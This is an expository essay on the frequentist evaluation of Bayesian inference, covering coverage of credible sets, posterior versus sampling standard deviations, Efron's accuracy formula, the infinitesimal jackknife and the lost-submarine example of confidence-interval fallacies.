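Statisticians can use this to check their computations. In complicated models, they often have to approximate the posterior, and the resulting set may not have the credibility they intended. Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from each one, and see how often the approximate set contains the parameter. They estimate this rate for simulated data that resemble the real data, because they want to know about the data in hand. One of their methods fits a regression that predicts whether the set contains the parameter from summaries of the simulated data. Such a check can reveal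 errors in the approximation, but it takes the prior and the model as given.

The theorem doesn't determine the coverage at any single θ. In the normal example, the prior pulls the estimate towards 95, so the coverage of the 95% credible interval falls from about 97% at θ = 95 to 88% at 103 and 58% at 111. The prior gives little weight to values as far out as 111, so they hardly affect the average coverage.

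### One fixed truth

*On the Uncertainty of the Bayesian Estimator* (2016), a dialogue by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is about how useful the average is to someone who faces a single fixed truth. A character called A is refereeing a manuscript whose authors have rebuilt a reasonable estimator with about seven levels of priors so that they can use the posterior to quantify their uncertainty. A's office-mate, Q, thinks this sounds like a good idea.

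Q explains credibility as betting odds. A doesn't see why anyone should care what odds someone else would accept, let alone a machine programmed with a convenient prior. Q then offers a myth in which the goddess Tyche draws θ from an urn each morning, according to the prior, and draws the data from that θ. The credible set contains θ on the stated share of days, as the average coverage theorem requires. A changes the myth so that θ is fixed and Tyche draws only the data. Now the share of days on which the set contains θ depends on θ, and it can be as far from the stated level as we like. Q asks whether 99% credible sets could contain θ only 1% of the time. A answers "Absolutely", and adds that Wasserman had been involved in a project where this happened.

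In the example with two types of block, suppose the prior probability of A is 0.99. The posterior probability of A is 99.8% after outcome 1, 99% after outcome 2 and 94% after outcome 3, so a Bayesian who wants at least 90% credibility can report {A} whatever the outcome. The coverage of this set averages 99% over the prior, but it is 100% if θ is A and zero if θ is B.

Q asks whether it is artificial to worry about the long-run share of correct answers. A points to brain imaging, in which researchers estimate the responses of tens of thousands of small regions at once and would not be happy if their 99% intervals were right for only 1% of the regions. This is a good reason to care about frequencies, but it is more an objection to bad priors than to Bayesian methods. So many parameters form an actual population of values, and if the prior matched that population and the model were right, about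 99% of the intervals would contain the true value. If half the blocks are type B, the analyst with the 0.99 prior reports an average credibility of about 98% and is right half the time. An empirical Bayes analyst could notice that outcome 3 is far more common than the prior implies and correct the prior.

A also appeals to the statistician D. A. S. Fraser, who had called the posterior "quick and dirty confidence" and shown that credible sets have the right coverage only under restrictive conditions. Fraser restated this view in his *Rejoinder to "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012). One *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011) notes that a Bayesian region assumes the true value came from a prior the statistician knows, while Fraser's examples test the region's coverage at every possible true value. Bayesian sets can fail that test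 even when they are calculated correctly. Another discussant (2011) strongly objected to Fraser's conclusion and called Bayesian inference the more complete framework.

Q's best counterargument is that coverage is easy to achieve. Someone could flip a biased coin for each possible value of θ and include that value in the set with probability 0.95. This procedure has 95% coverage but ignores the data. A agrees, and also requires the set to converge on the true value as data accumulate. Q then says that Bayesians are certain to be calibrated, meaning that their 95% claims come true 95% of the time. A replies that this certainty is itself subjective, because it comes from the same prior and model whose reliability is in question.

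A wants to know how differently the experiment could have turned out if the underlying reality were the same. Shalizi admits in a closing disclaimer that Q could have said more for the Bayesian side.

### What Bayesians say in reply

Jaynes had already argued that long-run performance is "a lesser problem", because a scientist has one data set and wants to know how accurately it determines the parameter. In his example, the sampling distribution for ten trials gives eight or more successes a probability of 0.46. If the first six trials produce only three successes, eight is no longer possible and the 0.46 is irrelevant. A method with excellent average performance may also do well on some samples and badly on others, and the scientist can't tell from the average which kind of sample they have. Jaynes therefore considered the width of the posterior the proper measure of an estimate's accuracy.

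Jaynes was right that we should use what we can learn from the data in hand. For someone holding a block that gave outcome 3, the 40% is more useful than the 90%, provided the factory's records are right. But the width of the posterior measures precision. The posterior variance is also the expected squared error of the posterior mean, but only if we take the expectation over the posterior, which already assumes the prior and the model. The analyst whose prior centred on 95 and whose readings averaged 140 would still report ±3.5. Jaynes's argument leaves open Shalizi's question about what connects such a number to the world.

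A Bayesian can also question the demand for good coverage at every θ. The confidence procedure reports {B} after outcome 3 to maintain coverage for type B blocks, but if the earlier prior of 0.99 on A is right, that report is wrong 94% of the time. Ignoring the prior discards useful information if it comes from good records, but the guarantee at every θ matters much more if the analyst chose the prior for convenience.

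Many Bayesians accept that they should test their methods by their frequency properties. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that applied Bayesians should use frequency calculations. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* gives the practical reason that all idealizations, including Bayesian ones, are oversimplified. Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, treats Bayesian statistics as a way to produce inferences and frequentist statistics as a way to evaluate them. He recommends looking at how a Bayesian method performs at particular reasonable values of θ, and under priors and data models other than the one the analyst used. Unlike frequentists who require coverage for every θ, he doesn't care about the worst case over all possible values.

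Berger proposes a test that he thinks even subjective Bayesians should accept. In it, a computer program helps many people turn their beliefs into priors and then gives them credible intervals. As with Neyman's rule, the people can all be working on different problems. If the average reported credibility is 90% but only 70% of the intervals contain the truth, something is very wrong. One likely cause is that people's priors are too narrow.

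People can carry out this test only where they eventually learn the true values, and they observe only an average over the parameters that came up. Gelman's *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics* (2012) calls such checks Bayesian because they don't hold θ fixed, though he understood Wasserman to be claiming them for frequentists too. A good record shows that the stated levels were right on average for the problems in the record. Coverage can still be poor at values of θ that seldom arise, so the record may not carry over to new problems where those values are common.

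## The two standard deviations of a Bayesian estimate

Analysts often report the posterior mean as their estimate. Because the posterior mean depends on the data, it has a sampling distribution, like any other estimator. Analysts can therefore report two standard deviations with it: the posterior standard deviation, calculated with the data held fixed, and the sampling standard deviation, calculated with the parameter held fixed. The two are almost equal in some problems, but in others one is several times the other.

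### A normal observation and a normal prior

Suppose an observation x comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ. (If x is the average of several readings, σ is its standard error.) The prior for θ is normal with mean μ0 and standard deviation τ. As in the example with 25 readings, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation, with weights proportional to 1/variance. The observation's share of the weight is

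B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

and the posterior mean is

θ̂ = (1 − B)μ0 + Bx

The posterior variance is 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²), which equals Bσ². The posterior standard deviation is therefore σ√B.

To find the sampling standard deviation, we fix θ and let x vary. The term (1 − B)μ0 is constant and Bx has standard deviation σB, so the sampling standard deviation is σB. The long-run average of x is θ, so the bias is

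E[θ̂] − θ = (1 − B)μ0 + Bθ − θ = (1 − B)(μ0 − θ)

Because B lies between 0 and 1, σB is smaller than σ√B. The prior pulls the estimate towards a constant, which biases it but also makes it vary less from sample to sample. In the example with 25 readings, B was 0.8 and the two standard deviations were close, at 1.79 for the posterior and 1.6 for the sampling distribution. The difference grows as the prior gets more weight.

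### Posterior variance as average squared error

The mean squared error of the posterior mean, at a fixed θ, is its variance plus its squared bias:

MSE(θ) = σ²B² + (1 − B)²(μ0 − θ)²

Now average this over the prior. The average of (μ0 − θ)² is the prior variance, τ², so

average MSE = σ²B² + (1 − B)²τ²

Since (1 − B)τ² = σ²τ²/(τ² + σ²) = σ²B, the last term is (1 − B)σ²B, and

average MSE = σ²B² + σ²B − σ²B² = σ²B

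The posterior variance includes an allowance for bias as well as for sampling variation, so the posterior standard deviation is a claim about accuracy. The allowance is the squared bias averaged over the values of θ that the prior makes likely, so its size depends on the prior. The sampling standard deviation has no such allowance and measures only precision.

A version of this identity holds for other models too. We can average the squared error of the posterior mean over the joint distribution of the parameter and the data in either order. Averaging over the data first gives the mean squared error at each θ, and averaging over the parameter first gives the posterior variance for each data set. The mean squared error averaged over the prior therefore equals the posterior variance averaged over the data. Average coverage equals average credibility for the same reason. In the normal model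 the posterior variance is the same for all data, so only the mean squared error needs averaging.

The posterior mean is biased if we hold θ fixed, with an average error of (1 − B)(μ0 − θ), but if we hold x fixed, its error averages to zero over the posterior. *Meta-analysis with a single study* examines both cases for Bayesian estimates of treatment effects by plotting the errors separately against the true effects and the observed effects.

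### A worked example

If σ is 10, τ is 5 and μ0 is 100, then B is 25/125, or 0.2. The posterior standard deviation is 10√0.2, or 4.47, and the sampling standard deviation is 10 × 0.2, or 2. The posterior variance, 20, is the sum of the sampling variance, 4, and the average squared bias, 16. The 95% credible set is θ̂ ± 8.77.

| True θ | Bias | Sampling standard deviation | RMSE | Coverage of the 95% credible set |
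|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 99.999% |
| 105 | −4 | 2 | 4.47 | 99% |
| 110 | −8 | 2 | 8.25 | 65% |
| 115 | −12 | 2 | 12.17 | 5% |
| 120 | −16 | 2 | 16.12 | 0.015% |

The analyst reports the same two standard deviations in every row. The RMSE equals the posterior standard deviation when θ is 105, exactly one prior standard deviation from the prior mean of 100. The credible set is wider than necessary when θ is closer to 100 and too narrow when θ is further away. When θ is 120, the set almost never contains it, but the prior gives values at least 20 away from 100 a probability of only about 1 in 16,000.

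An interval based on the sampling standard deviation would do worse. The interval θ̂ ± 3.92 has 95% coverage when θ is 100, but only 48% when θ is 105 and 2% when θ is 110. The posterior probability that it contains θ is 62%.

The prior may still be worth using. Without it, the analyst would report x, which is unbiased and has an RMSE of 10 whatever θ is. The posterior mean is more accurate than x if θ is within about 12.2 of 100, and less accurate otherwise. The statistician Christian Hennig described this trade-off in a comment on McKinney's blog post *On Efron's "Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates"*. He expected a prior to reduce mean squared error if the true value is about where the prior is concentrated, and to increase it elsewhere.

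Cancer researchers face this choice in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of tumour. A Bayesian model can pull the estimated response rate for each type towards the pooled rate for all types. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* reanalyses one such trial. For breast cancer, the response rate was 31.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.0% to 58.7%. The Bayesian estimate was 30.0%, close to the pooled rate of 29.5%, and the credible interval was narrower, from 12.5% to 51.7%. The paper measures the benefit of the prior as an equivalent number of extra patients. This number was small or negative for tumour types with response rates far from the pooled rate, because the likely bias offset the gain in precision.

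*A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* found a similar trade-off in simulations of correlations between traits that researchers can't observe directly. The posterior means were too low on average, especially in small samples, but they varied less than the other estimates and had a lower RMSE overall.

### Efron's accuracy formula

Most models have no simple expression for the posterior mean, so its sampling standard deviation is harder to find. Analysts usually approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation that produces thousands of draws from it. They could estimate the sampling standard deviation by bootstrapping the whole analysis, but that means running a new simulation for each of perhaps hundreds of resampled data sets.

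Efron (2013), in *Frequentist accuracy of Bayesian estimates*, showed that the original draws are enough. (Efron (2015) published the work in a journal under the same title.) Let t(θ) be the quantity of interest and θ̂ its posterior mean. If θ̂ changes smoothly with the data, its sampling standard deviation is approximately its slope, dθ̂/dx, times the standard deviation of x. Efron proved that the slope is a posterior covariance:

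dθ̂/dx = cov(t(θ), α(θ) | x), where α(θ) = ∂ log f(x; θ)/∂x

This derivative is with respect to the data, whereas Fisher information uses the derivative with respect to the parameter. A small change in x makes some parameter values more likely relative to others. If those values tend to have a higher t, the posterior mean rises, and the covariance measures how strong that tendency is.

The proof needs only the quotient rule. By Bayes' rule the posterior mean is a ratio, N(x)/m(x), where

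N(x) = ∫ t(θ)π(θ)f(x; θ)dθ and m(x) = ∫ π(θ)f(x; θ)dθ

The derivative of f with respect to x is α(θ)f, so differentiating either integral just puts an extra α(θ) inside it. Dividing by m(x) turns these integrals into posterior averages, and the quotient rule gives

dθ̂/dx = E[t(θ)α(θ) | x] − E[t(θ) | x]E[α(θ) | x]

which is the covariance. When the data consist of several numbers, c is the list of covariances, one for each number, and V is the covariance matrix of the data under the estimated parameters. The general accuracy formula is then

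sampling standard deviation ≈ √(cᵀVc)

We can check the formula on the normal example, where α(θ) is (θ − x)/σ². Its posterior covariance with θ is the posterior variance divided by σ², which equals B. Multiplying by the standard deviation of x gives σB, as before. The formula is exact here because the posterior mean is a linear function of x.

The formula works for any prior and any posterior average, including a posterior probability. But "accuracy" in the paper's title means sampling variation, which ISO calls precision. The formula gives 2 for every row of the table above, including the last, where the RMSE is 16.

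### Results for diabetes and prostate cancer

Efron applied the formula to 442 diabetes patients. He used a linear model with ten measurements, such as age, blood pressure and body mass index, to predict how far each patient's disease would progress in a year. The prior, from earlier work by Park and Casella, favoured coefficients near zero. For patient 125, the posterior mean of the predicted progression was 0.248 on a standardized scale. The posterior standard deviation was 0.072 and the sampling standard deviation was 0.071.

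The posterior probability that this patient's progression was at most 0.3 was 0.762, and the formula gave that probability a sampling standard deviation of 0.304. This large value follows from the close agreement between the posterior and sampling standard deviations of the progression estimate, 0.072 and 0.071. The posterior was nearly normal, and 0.3 lies only 0.7 posterior standard deviations above its mean. If another sample moved the mean down by 0.071, the probability would rise to about 0.96, and an equal move up would lower it to about 0.40.

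The probability of 0.762 already reflects the uncertainty about the progression, so treating the ±0.304 as extra uncertainty about the patient would count much of the same uncertainty twice. The error bar is still useful to readers who might mistake "76% probable" for a stable finding. As Efron says, the probability is exact for someone who takes the prior literally, and others should interpret it cautiously.

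An error bar of ±0.304 also extends above 1, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Efron therefore gives a more refined bootstrap method that keeps the limits between 0 and 1. The probability that progression is at most 0.28 is 0.67, and the method's 68% interval for this probability runs from 0.28 to 0.92.

The two standard deviations can differ more than they did for patient 125. For any weighted sum of the model's coefficients, the ratio of sampling variance to posterior variance can range from 0.098 to 1.014. At the low end, the sampling standard deviation is less than a third of the posterior one. In the normal example this ratio is B, the weight on the data, so 0.098 corresponds to giving the data about a tenth of the weight. For the actual patients, the ratio ranged from 0.670 to 0.991 and averaged 0.903.

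The prior can bias an estimate even when the ratio is near 1. The maximum likelihood estimate for patient 125 was 0.316 with a standard error of 0.076, so the prior had moved the estimate down by about 0.9 standard errors. The logarithm of Park and Casella's prior falls in a straight line on each side of zero, so for a coefficient well away from zero, the prior shifts the whole posterior by a fixed amount without changing its width. If the shift were about this large in every sample, a nominal 95% interval would have coverage of only about 85%, yet the two standard deviations would still match. Efron calls this kind of shift "definitional bias" and suggests that a supposedly uninformative prior should not produce much of it. Most of the other patients had smaller shifts.

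In his prostate cancer example, the same data can support one conclusion well and another poorly. Researchers had compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 patients and 50 controls and obtained a test statistic for each gene. For a gene with a test statistic of 4, the estimated effect was 3.04, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.336 and a sampling standard deviation of 0.349.

Efron then asked which polynomial best described the distribution of the test statistics. Degree four had a posterior probability of 36% and degree eight had 45%, with sampling standard deviations of 32% and 40%. The two probabilities had a sampling correlation of −0.84, so samples that raised one tended to lower the other. He inferred that the estimated parameters lay close to the boundary between the regions where degree four and degree eight are best. A small change in the data could then reverse the choice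 of model.

### The infinitesimal jackknife

Efron's formula takes the variability of the data, V, from the model. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, take it from the scatter of the observations instead. They imagine giving each observation a weight, normally 1, and ask how the posterior mean changes if one weight increases slightly. By the same quotient-rule argument, the rate of change is the posterior covariance between the quantity of interest and that observation's log-likelihood. With n observations, the influence of observation i is

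ψi = n × cov(t(θ), log f(xi; θ) | x)

and the estimated sampling standard deviation is the standard deviation of these n influences divided by √n. Like Efron's formula, this needs only one set of posterior draws.

In the example with 25 normal readings, the influence of each reading is B times its distance from the average reading, plus a constant. The jackknife standard deviation is therefore Bs/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 10 but the readings have a standard deviation of 15, the jackknife gives 0.8 × 15/5, or 2.4. The posterior standard deviation is still 1.79 and Efron's formula still gives 1.6, because both rely on the assumed 10.

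Luo and Ji (2026), in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, compared the posterior standard deviation, the jackknife and the bootstrap on simulated data. One of their targets was an indirect effect, in which one variable affects another through a third. When the model was right, all three came within 4% of the actual sampling standard deviation. They then fitted a normal model to data with occasional extreme errors and uneven scatter. The posterior standard deviation was 62% to 83% too small. The jackknife was 32% to 51% too small, and the bootstrap was similar.

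Luo and Ji also report that jackknife intervals had coverage of 92% to 94% in these simulations. They counted an interval as a success if it contained the average of all the estimates, whether or not it contained the true effect. This is a fair test of a standard error, but it does not measure bias.

The jackknife can also fail in models with a separate parameter for each of many small groups. Giordano and Broderick simulated counts of animals at different sites, each with its own typical count. With about one observation per site, the jackknife underestimated the sampling variance however many sites there were. With about ten per site, its estimate was much closer.

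Such models also raise Fisher's question of which population the data come from. Researchers could repeat the survey at the same sites or at new ones. The jackknife estimates the variation across repeated surveys at the same sites, while the posterior allows for differences between sites.

Giordano and Broderick's largest example applies an election model published by *The Economist* to 361 national polls from the 2016 US presidential election. The posterior variance of the Democratic candidate's vote share was more than ten times the variance from resampling the polls. Most of the posterior uncertainty came from other parts of the model, such as the biases of the polling firms, so more polls of the same kind would have made little difference to it. A forecaster who reported only the sampling standard deviation would have left out most of the uncertainty. The jackknife and the bootstrap reached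 the same broad conclusion. The bootstrap took about 1,231 hours of computing, compared with 27 hours for the original analysis.

Giordano and Broderick argue that even a strict Bayesian can use the sampling standard deviation to measure how sensitive the estimate is to the particular sample. If resampling moves the estimate by much more than the width of the credible interval, the analyst should distrust the model. In the election example, resampling moved the estimate by much less, so the forecast did not depend heavily on which polls the firms happened to conduct.

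### Is the posterior standard deviation enough?

Efron accepts the posterior standard deviation as the measure of an estimate's accuracy if the prior rests on genuine past experience. The identity above supports this. If the parameters really come from the prior and the model is right, the posterior variance is the average squared error, including bias, and the sampling standard deviation adds no further information about accuracy.

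The condition is strict, though. *Partially Bayes p-values for large scale inference* (2025) makes a similar point about its own Bayesian method, which is automatically calibrated only if the analyst's prior is identical to the one that generated the parameters. Suppose the parameters in the worked example do centre on 100, but with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5. The RMSE over all the parameters is then 8.25 instead of 4.47, and the 95% credible sets contain the true value only 71% of the time.

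Many priors have no such basis, and analysts often choose them because they are conventional, convenient or supposedly uninformative. Efron says he might like the resulting estimate but not trust a "self-selected choice of prior" to determine its accuracy, and he proposes the sampling standard deviation as an alternative. He recommends checking how the answer changes with the data as well as with the prior, which is the usual check.

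The formula that McKinney praises as "detached from priors" applies to every prior, but its result can depend heavily on which one the analyst chose, so it doesn't end the arguments about whose prior is better. If the analyst in the worked example halves the prior standard deviation to 2.5, the sampling standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.59. An overconfident prior makes the estimate look better on this measure because the estimate barely responds to the data and so varies little from sample to sample. The sampling standard deviation can therefore reveal instability, but it can't replace the posterior standard deviation as a measure of accuracy unless the analyst also examines the bias.

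In a note on the post, Mayo asks whether statisticians should want their numbers to agree when they disagree about what the numbers mean. The estimate for Patient 125 gives her doubt some support, since the standard deviations matched even though the prior had moved the estimate by most of a standard error.

Bias is hardest to estimate when the prior matters most. In the worked example, the difference between the posterior mean and x is an unbiased estimate of the bias, but it has a standard deviation of (1 − B)σ, or 8. If the true bias is −8, an analyst could easily estimate it as zero.

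Little (2011), in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, favors Bayesian methods for drawing conclusions from a model and frequentist methods for developing and checking it. Once the analyst has a model, the model and prior determine the Bayesian answer. Frequentist theory often gives no single answer, and for some standard problems, such as comparing two normal means with different unknown variances, no procedure has exact coverage. But the true model is never known, and strict Bayesian methods have no built-in protection against a bad model. Little therefore wants 95% credible intervals to contain the parameter in about 95% of repeated samples.

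Little draws on Rubin, who argued in a 1984 paper that people who apply statistics should reason as Bayesians but keep their conclusions "calibrated to the real world". Rubin held that frequency calculations make Bayesian statements scientific because they allow data to show that the statements are wrong. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) applies this approach to trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics, to a treatment, but does not recommend calibration as a universal tool.

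Little describes two ways to check a model. The statistician George Box proposed comparing the data with what the model and prior together predicted beforehand. In the worked example, the prediction for x is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, so an observation outside 78.1 to 121.9 would cast doubt on the model or prior. Little objects that this check depends on the prior even where the prior hardly affects the posterior, which causes problems with uninformative priors. Rubin's check compares the data with new data simulated from the posterior. It depends less on the prior, but it uses the observation twice, because the posterior has already shifted towards x.

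Neither check is powerful with a single observation. If θ is 120, the credible set misses it more than 99.9% of the time, but Box's check gives a warning in only about 42% of samples and Rubin's in about 25%. With 25 observations, Box's check would almost always give a warning. But by then the data get 86% of the weight and the credible set's coverage has risen to about 70%. The checks therefore work best when the prior has the least influence on the estimate. An analyst with few data and a strong prior needs evidence for the prior from elsewhere, such as the true values of similar quantities.

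## When the width of an interval misstates what the data show

Even when the model is correct and a procedure has exactly the stated coverage for every value of the parameter, the width of its intervals can be a poor guide to what the data show. Statisticians often illustrate this with two observations from a uniform distribution, a problem that Welch analysed in 1939 and that Morey and colleagues retell as a story about a lost submarine.

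### The lost submarine

A submarine is 10 m long, and its rescue hatch is halfway along, at an unknown position θ. Rescuers on the surface have one chance to drop a line and want it to land as close to the hatch as possible. They see two bubbles. Each rises straight up from a random point on the submarine, independently of the other, so its position is uniformly distributed between θ − 5 and θ + 5.

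Let x1 and x2 be the lower and higher of the two positions, x̄ their midpoint and d the distance between them. Each bubble has a density of 1/10 along the submarine, so the joint density of the data is 1/100 if θ is within 5 m of both bubbles and zero otherwise. The likelihood is therefore flat over the range

x̄ − (5 − d/2) < θ < x̄ + (5 − d/2)

and zero outside it. The width of this range is 10 − d. The data rule out every position outside the range and do not favour any position inside it.

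If the bubbles appear at 1 and 1.5 m, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 m, a range of 9.5 m. If they appear at 0.5 and 9.5 m, they must have come from near opposite ends of the submarine, so the hatch lies between 4.5 and 5.5 m, a range of only 1 m. The rescuers can therefore tell from the distance between the bubbles, d, how precisely the data locate the hatch.

The standard error of the midpoint is the same whatever the spacing between the two bubbles. One bubble's position has a standard deviation of 10/√12, or 2.89 m, so the midpoint of two has a standard error of 2.04 m. But among samples with a particular spacing d, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 m of the hatch, so its standard deviation is (10 − d)/√12. That is 2.74 m when d is 0.5 m and 0.29 m when d is 9 m.

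### Four intervals with the same coverage

Four statisticians on board each offer the rescuers a 50% interval centred on x̄.

The first interval uses the sampling distribution of the midpoint x̄, which falls within h metres of the hatch with probability 1 − (1 − h/5)². Setting this to 0.5 gives h = 5 − 5/√2, or 1.46 m, so the interval is always x̄ ± 1.46 m.

The second statistician reports the interval between the two bubbles, x̄ ± d/2. Each bubble is equally likely to be on either side of the hatch, so the two are on opposite sides half the time. This method is nonparametric, meaning it depends only on θ being the distribution's median, not on the distribution's shape.

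The third procedure starts with the nonparametric interval and removes any impossible positions, which doesn't change the coverage. When d is more than 5, the bubbles are further apart than the possible range is wide, so the interval shrinks to that range, x̄ ± (5 − d/2). Statisticians call this the most powerful procedure because each end of the interval comes from the one-sided test that is best at rejecting false positions.

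The fourth is Bayesian and uses a flat prior, so the posterior has the same flat shape as the likelihood. The central half of the posterior is x̄ ± (5 − d/2)/2.

All four procedures have 50% coverage wherever the hatch is. The coverage for a particular spacing d is the half-width of the interval divided by 5 − d/2, the half-width of the possible range. If the result is more than 1, the interval is certain to contain the hatch.

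| Procedure | Width when d = 0.5 (m) | Coverage when d = 0.5 | Width when d = 9 (m) | Coverage when d = 9 | Average width over all samples (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | 2.93 | 31% | 2.93 | 100% | 2.93 |
| Nonparametric | 0.5 | 5% | 9 | 100% | 3.33 |
| Most powerful | 0.5 | 5% | 1 | 100% | 2.50 |
| Flat-prior Bayesian | 4.75 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 3.33 |

Three of the statisticians report "50%" intervals that must contain the hatch when the bubbles are 9 m apart, and two of them report intervals that miss it 95% of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart. Only the Bayesian interval has 50% coverage at every spacing.

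### Relevant subsets

Fisher called a subset of samples relevant if we can recognise it from the data and the interval's coverage within it differs from the overall coverage. Samples with d = 0.5 are a relevant subset for the first three procedures. The overall coverage of 50% is an average over such subsets. For example, the nonparametric interval contains the hatch in all samples with d above 5, a quarter of all samples, but in only a third of the rest.

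An interval from bubbles 0.5 m apart therefore belongs to at least two long-run sequences. Nonparametric intervals contain the hatch in 50% of all samples, but in 5% of samples with the same spacing. Both figures are correct, and philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. The rescuers know the spacing, so the 5% figure is much more useful to them.

Student's t intervals for a normal mean have relevant subsets too, since wider intervals contain the mean more often. Suppose an analyst has five readings. If the sample standard deviation is half the true one, the 95% interval contains the mean only about 83% of the time, but if it is one and a half times the true one, the interval almost always contains the mean. The analyst usually doesn't know the true standard deviation, so can't tell directly which case applies, though someone who has used the same instrument for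 years may have a good idea.

### Three fallacies

Morey and colleagues use the submarine to illustrate three mistakes that people make about confidence intervals.

The "fundamental confidence fallacy" is to infer from a procedure's 50% coverage that a particular interval has a 50% probability of containing the parameter. Neyman ruled out this inference from the start. In an extreme example, a procedure reports the whole ocean if the first bubble is further along than the second, and otherwise reports a single point under the rescue boat. It has 50% coverage, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the parameter.

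They also argue that the inference leads to a contradiction. All four intervals have the same centre, so for any sample they are nested. If a narrow interval and a wider one around it each had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the hatch would have zero probability of being in the space between them, yet it is sometimes there.

In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) replies that looking at two intervals together is a combined procedure with its own coverage. Lee simulated the sampling-distribution and most powerful intervals, and at least one of them contained the hatch in about 58.5% of samples. In about 17% of samples, the outer interval contained it and the inner one did not, and each interval was the outer one in about half of these cases. The chance of containing the hatch also depended on which interval was inside the other. When the most powerful interval was the outer one,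 it contained the hatch 79% of the time, and the same calculation gives 59% for the inner interval. These figures are consistent with each other, but neither is the stated 50%. Lee's reply therefore shows that frequentists can avoid the contradiction only by giving up the stated level for the particular intervals observed, as Morey and colleagues said they would have to.

The "precision fallacy" is to take the width of a confidence interval as a measure of how precisely we know the parameter. Of the four procedures, only the Bayesian one gives intervals that widen steadily as the range of possible positions widens. The sampling-distribution interval has a fixed width. The nonparametric interval narrows as the range widens, so it is narrowest when the data are least informative. The most powerful interval widens with the range until the range reaches 5 m, then narrows as the range grows further.

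The most powerful interval can be the same for very good and very bad data. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 m give an interval from 1 to 1.5 m, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6 m. With the first pair, the hatch could be anywhere in a range of 9.5 m, but with the second it must be inside the interval. A reader who saw only the interval could not tell which pair had produced it, though the close pair is 19 times as likely. Averaged over the two cases, an interval this narrow contains the hatch about 10% of the time.

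Morey and colleagues also give an example with ordinary t intervals. A researcher and a PhD student randomly split data from 50 participants in half. The student's 95% interval is 52 ± 2 and the researcher's is 53 ± 4. The student wants to give her own mean more weight because her interval is half as wide. Weighting the means by 1/variance would give 52.2, but the mean of all 50 participants is 52.5. The two means are equally precise because the halves are the same size and come from the same population. The intervals differ in width only because the sample standard deviations differ by chance. Chance would rarely make one interval twice as wide as the other with 25 people in each half, but it often would with four or five.

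The "likelihood fallacy" is to assume that values inside an interval are plausible and values outside it are not. When the bubbles are 0.5 m apart, the nonparametric and most powerful intervals leave out 9 m of positions that fit the data exactly as well as the 0.5 m they include. When the bubbles are 9 m apart, the nonparametric interval includes 8 m of impossible positions.

### Why the most powerful procedure ranks first

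Coverage alone can't be enough, since the procedure that reports either the ocean or a single point has the right coverage. Neyman's theory therefore adds the criterion that, among procedures with the same coverage, the better one includes false values less often. A point 2 m to one side of the hatch is in the most powerful interval in 30% of samples, the sampling-distribution interval in 35%, the Bayesian interval in 39% and the nonparametric interval in 42%. The most powerful procedure does better than the other three at every false position within 5 m of the hatch. The sampling-distribution procedure always does better than the Bayesian one, while the Bayesian and nonparametric procedures each do better at some distances. Welch concluded from such comparisons that the Bayesian interval was not the best way to construct confidence limits.

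This happens because an extra metre of width adds more to the chance of containing the hatch when the bubbles are far apart. For a given spacing d, each metre inside the possible range adds 1/(10 − d), which is about 11 percentage points when d is 0.5 and 100 when d is 9. A procedure that has to reach 50% coverage overall with little width should therefore use its width on the informative samples rather than the uninformative ones. The most powerful procedure does this, so its intervals are very narrow when the bubbles are close together. The Bayesian interval is 4.75 m wide when d is 0.5, even though each metre adds little at that spacing.

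Taking this logic further leads to a stranger procedure, which gives the whole possible range if the bubbles are more than 2.93 m apart and an empty set otherwise. The set is empty in half of all samples, but the procedure still has 50% coverage, and its average width is 2.36 m, less than the 2.50 m of the most powerful procedure.

The ranking is useful to an agency that has many lost submarines to find and can search only a limited total length of seabed. It would find more of them by searching where the bubbles are far apart and skipping the least promising cases. But rescuers with one submarine and bubbles half a metre apart need to know how far from the midpoint the hatch might be, and they can't learn that from averages over other samples. The choice between the most powerful interval and the Bayesian one depends on which of these problems we have.

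### Conditioning on the spacing

A frequentist can also get the Bayesian interval without using a prior. The distribution of the spacing does not depend on θ, so we can treat d as part of the description of the experiment, much like the number of readings, and work out coverage only over samples with the same d. Given d, the ratio

(x̄ − θ)/(5 − d/2)

is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 whatever θ is, which makes it a pivot. It lies between −0.5 and 0.5 half the time, and rearranging gives x̄ ± (5 − d/2)/2. This is Fisher's remedy, and it works here because the relevant feature of the data is easy to identify. The agreement with the Bayesian interval also depends on the flat prior. If the rescuers had a prior based on the submarine's last known position, the coverage of their credible interval would vary with θ, as it did for the normal prior.

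Lee keeps the original intervals but changes the number reported with them. He asks what probability a frequentist should give that an interval contains the parameter, here the hatch's position, if that forecast will be scored. He uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains the parameter and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always stating that the interval contains the hatch, as Neyman recommended, scores 0.50 on average. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Reporting how often nonparametric intervals of the observed width contain the hatch scores about 0.12. For a nonparametric interval 2.5 m wide, that forecast is 33%.

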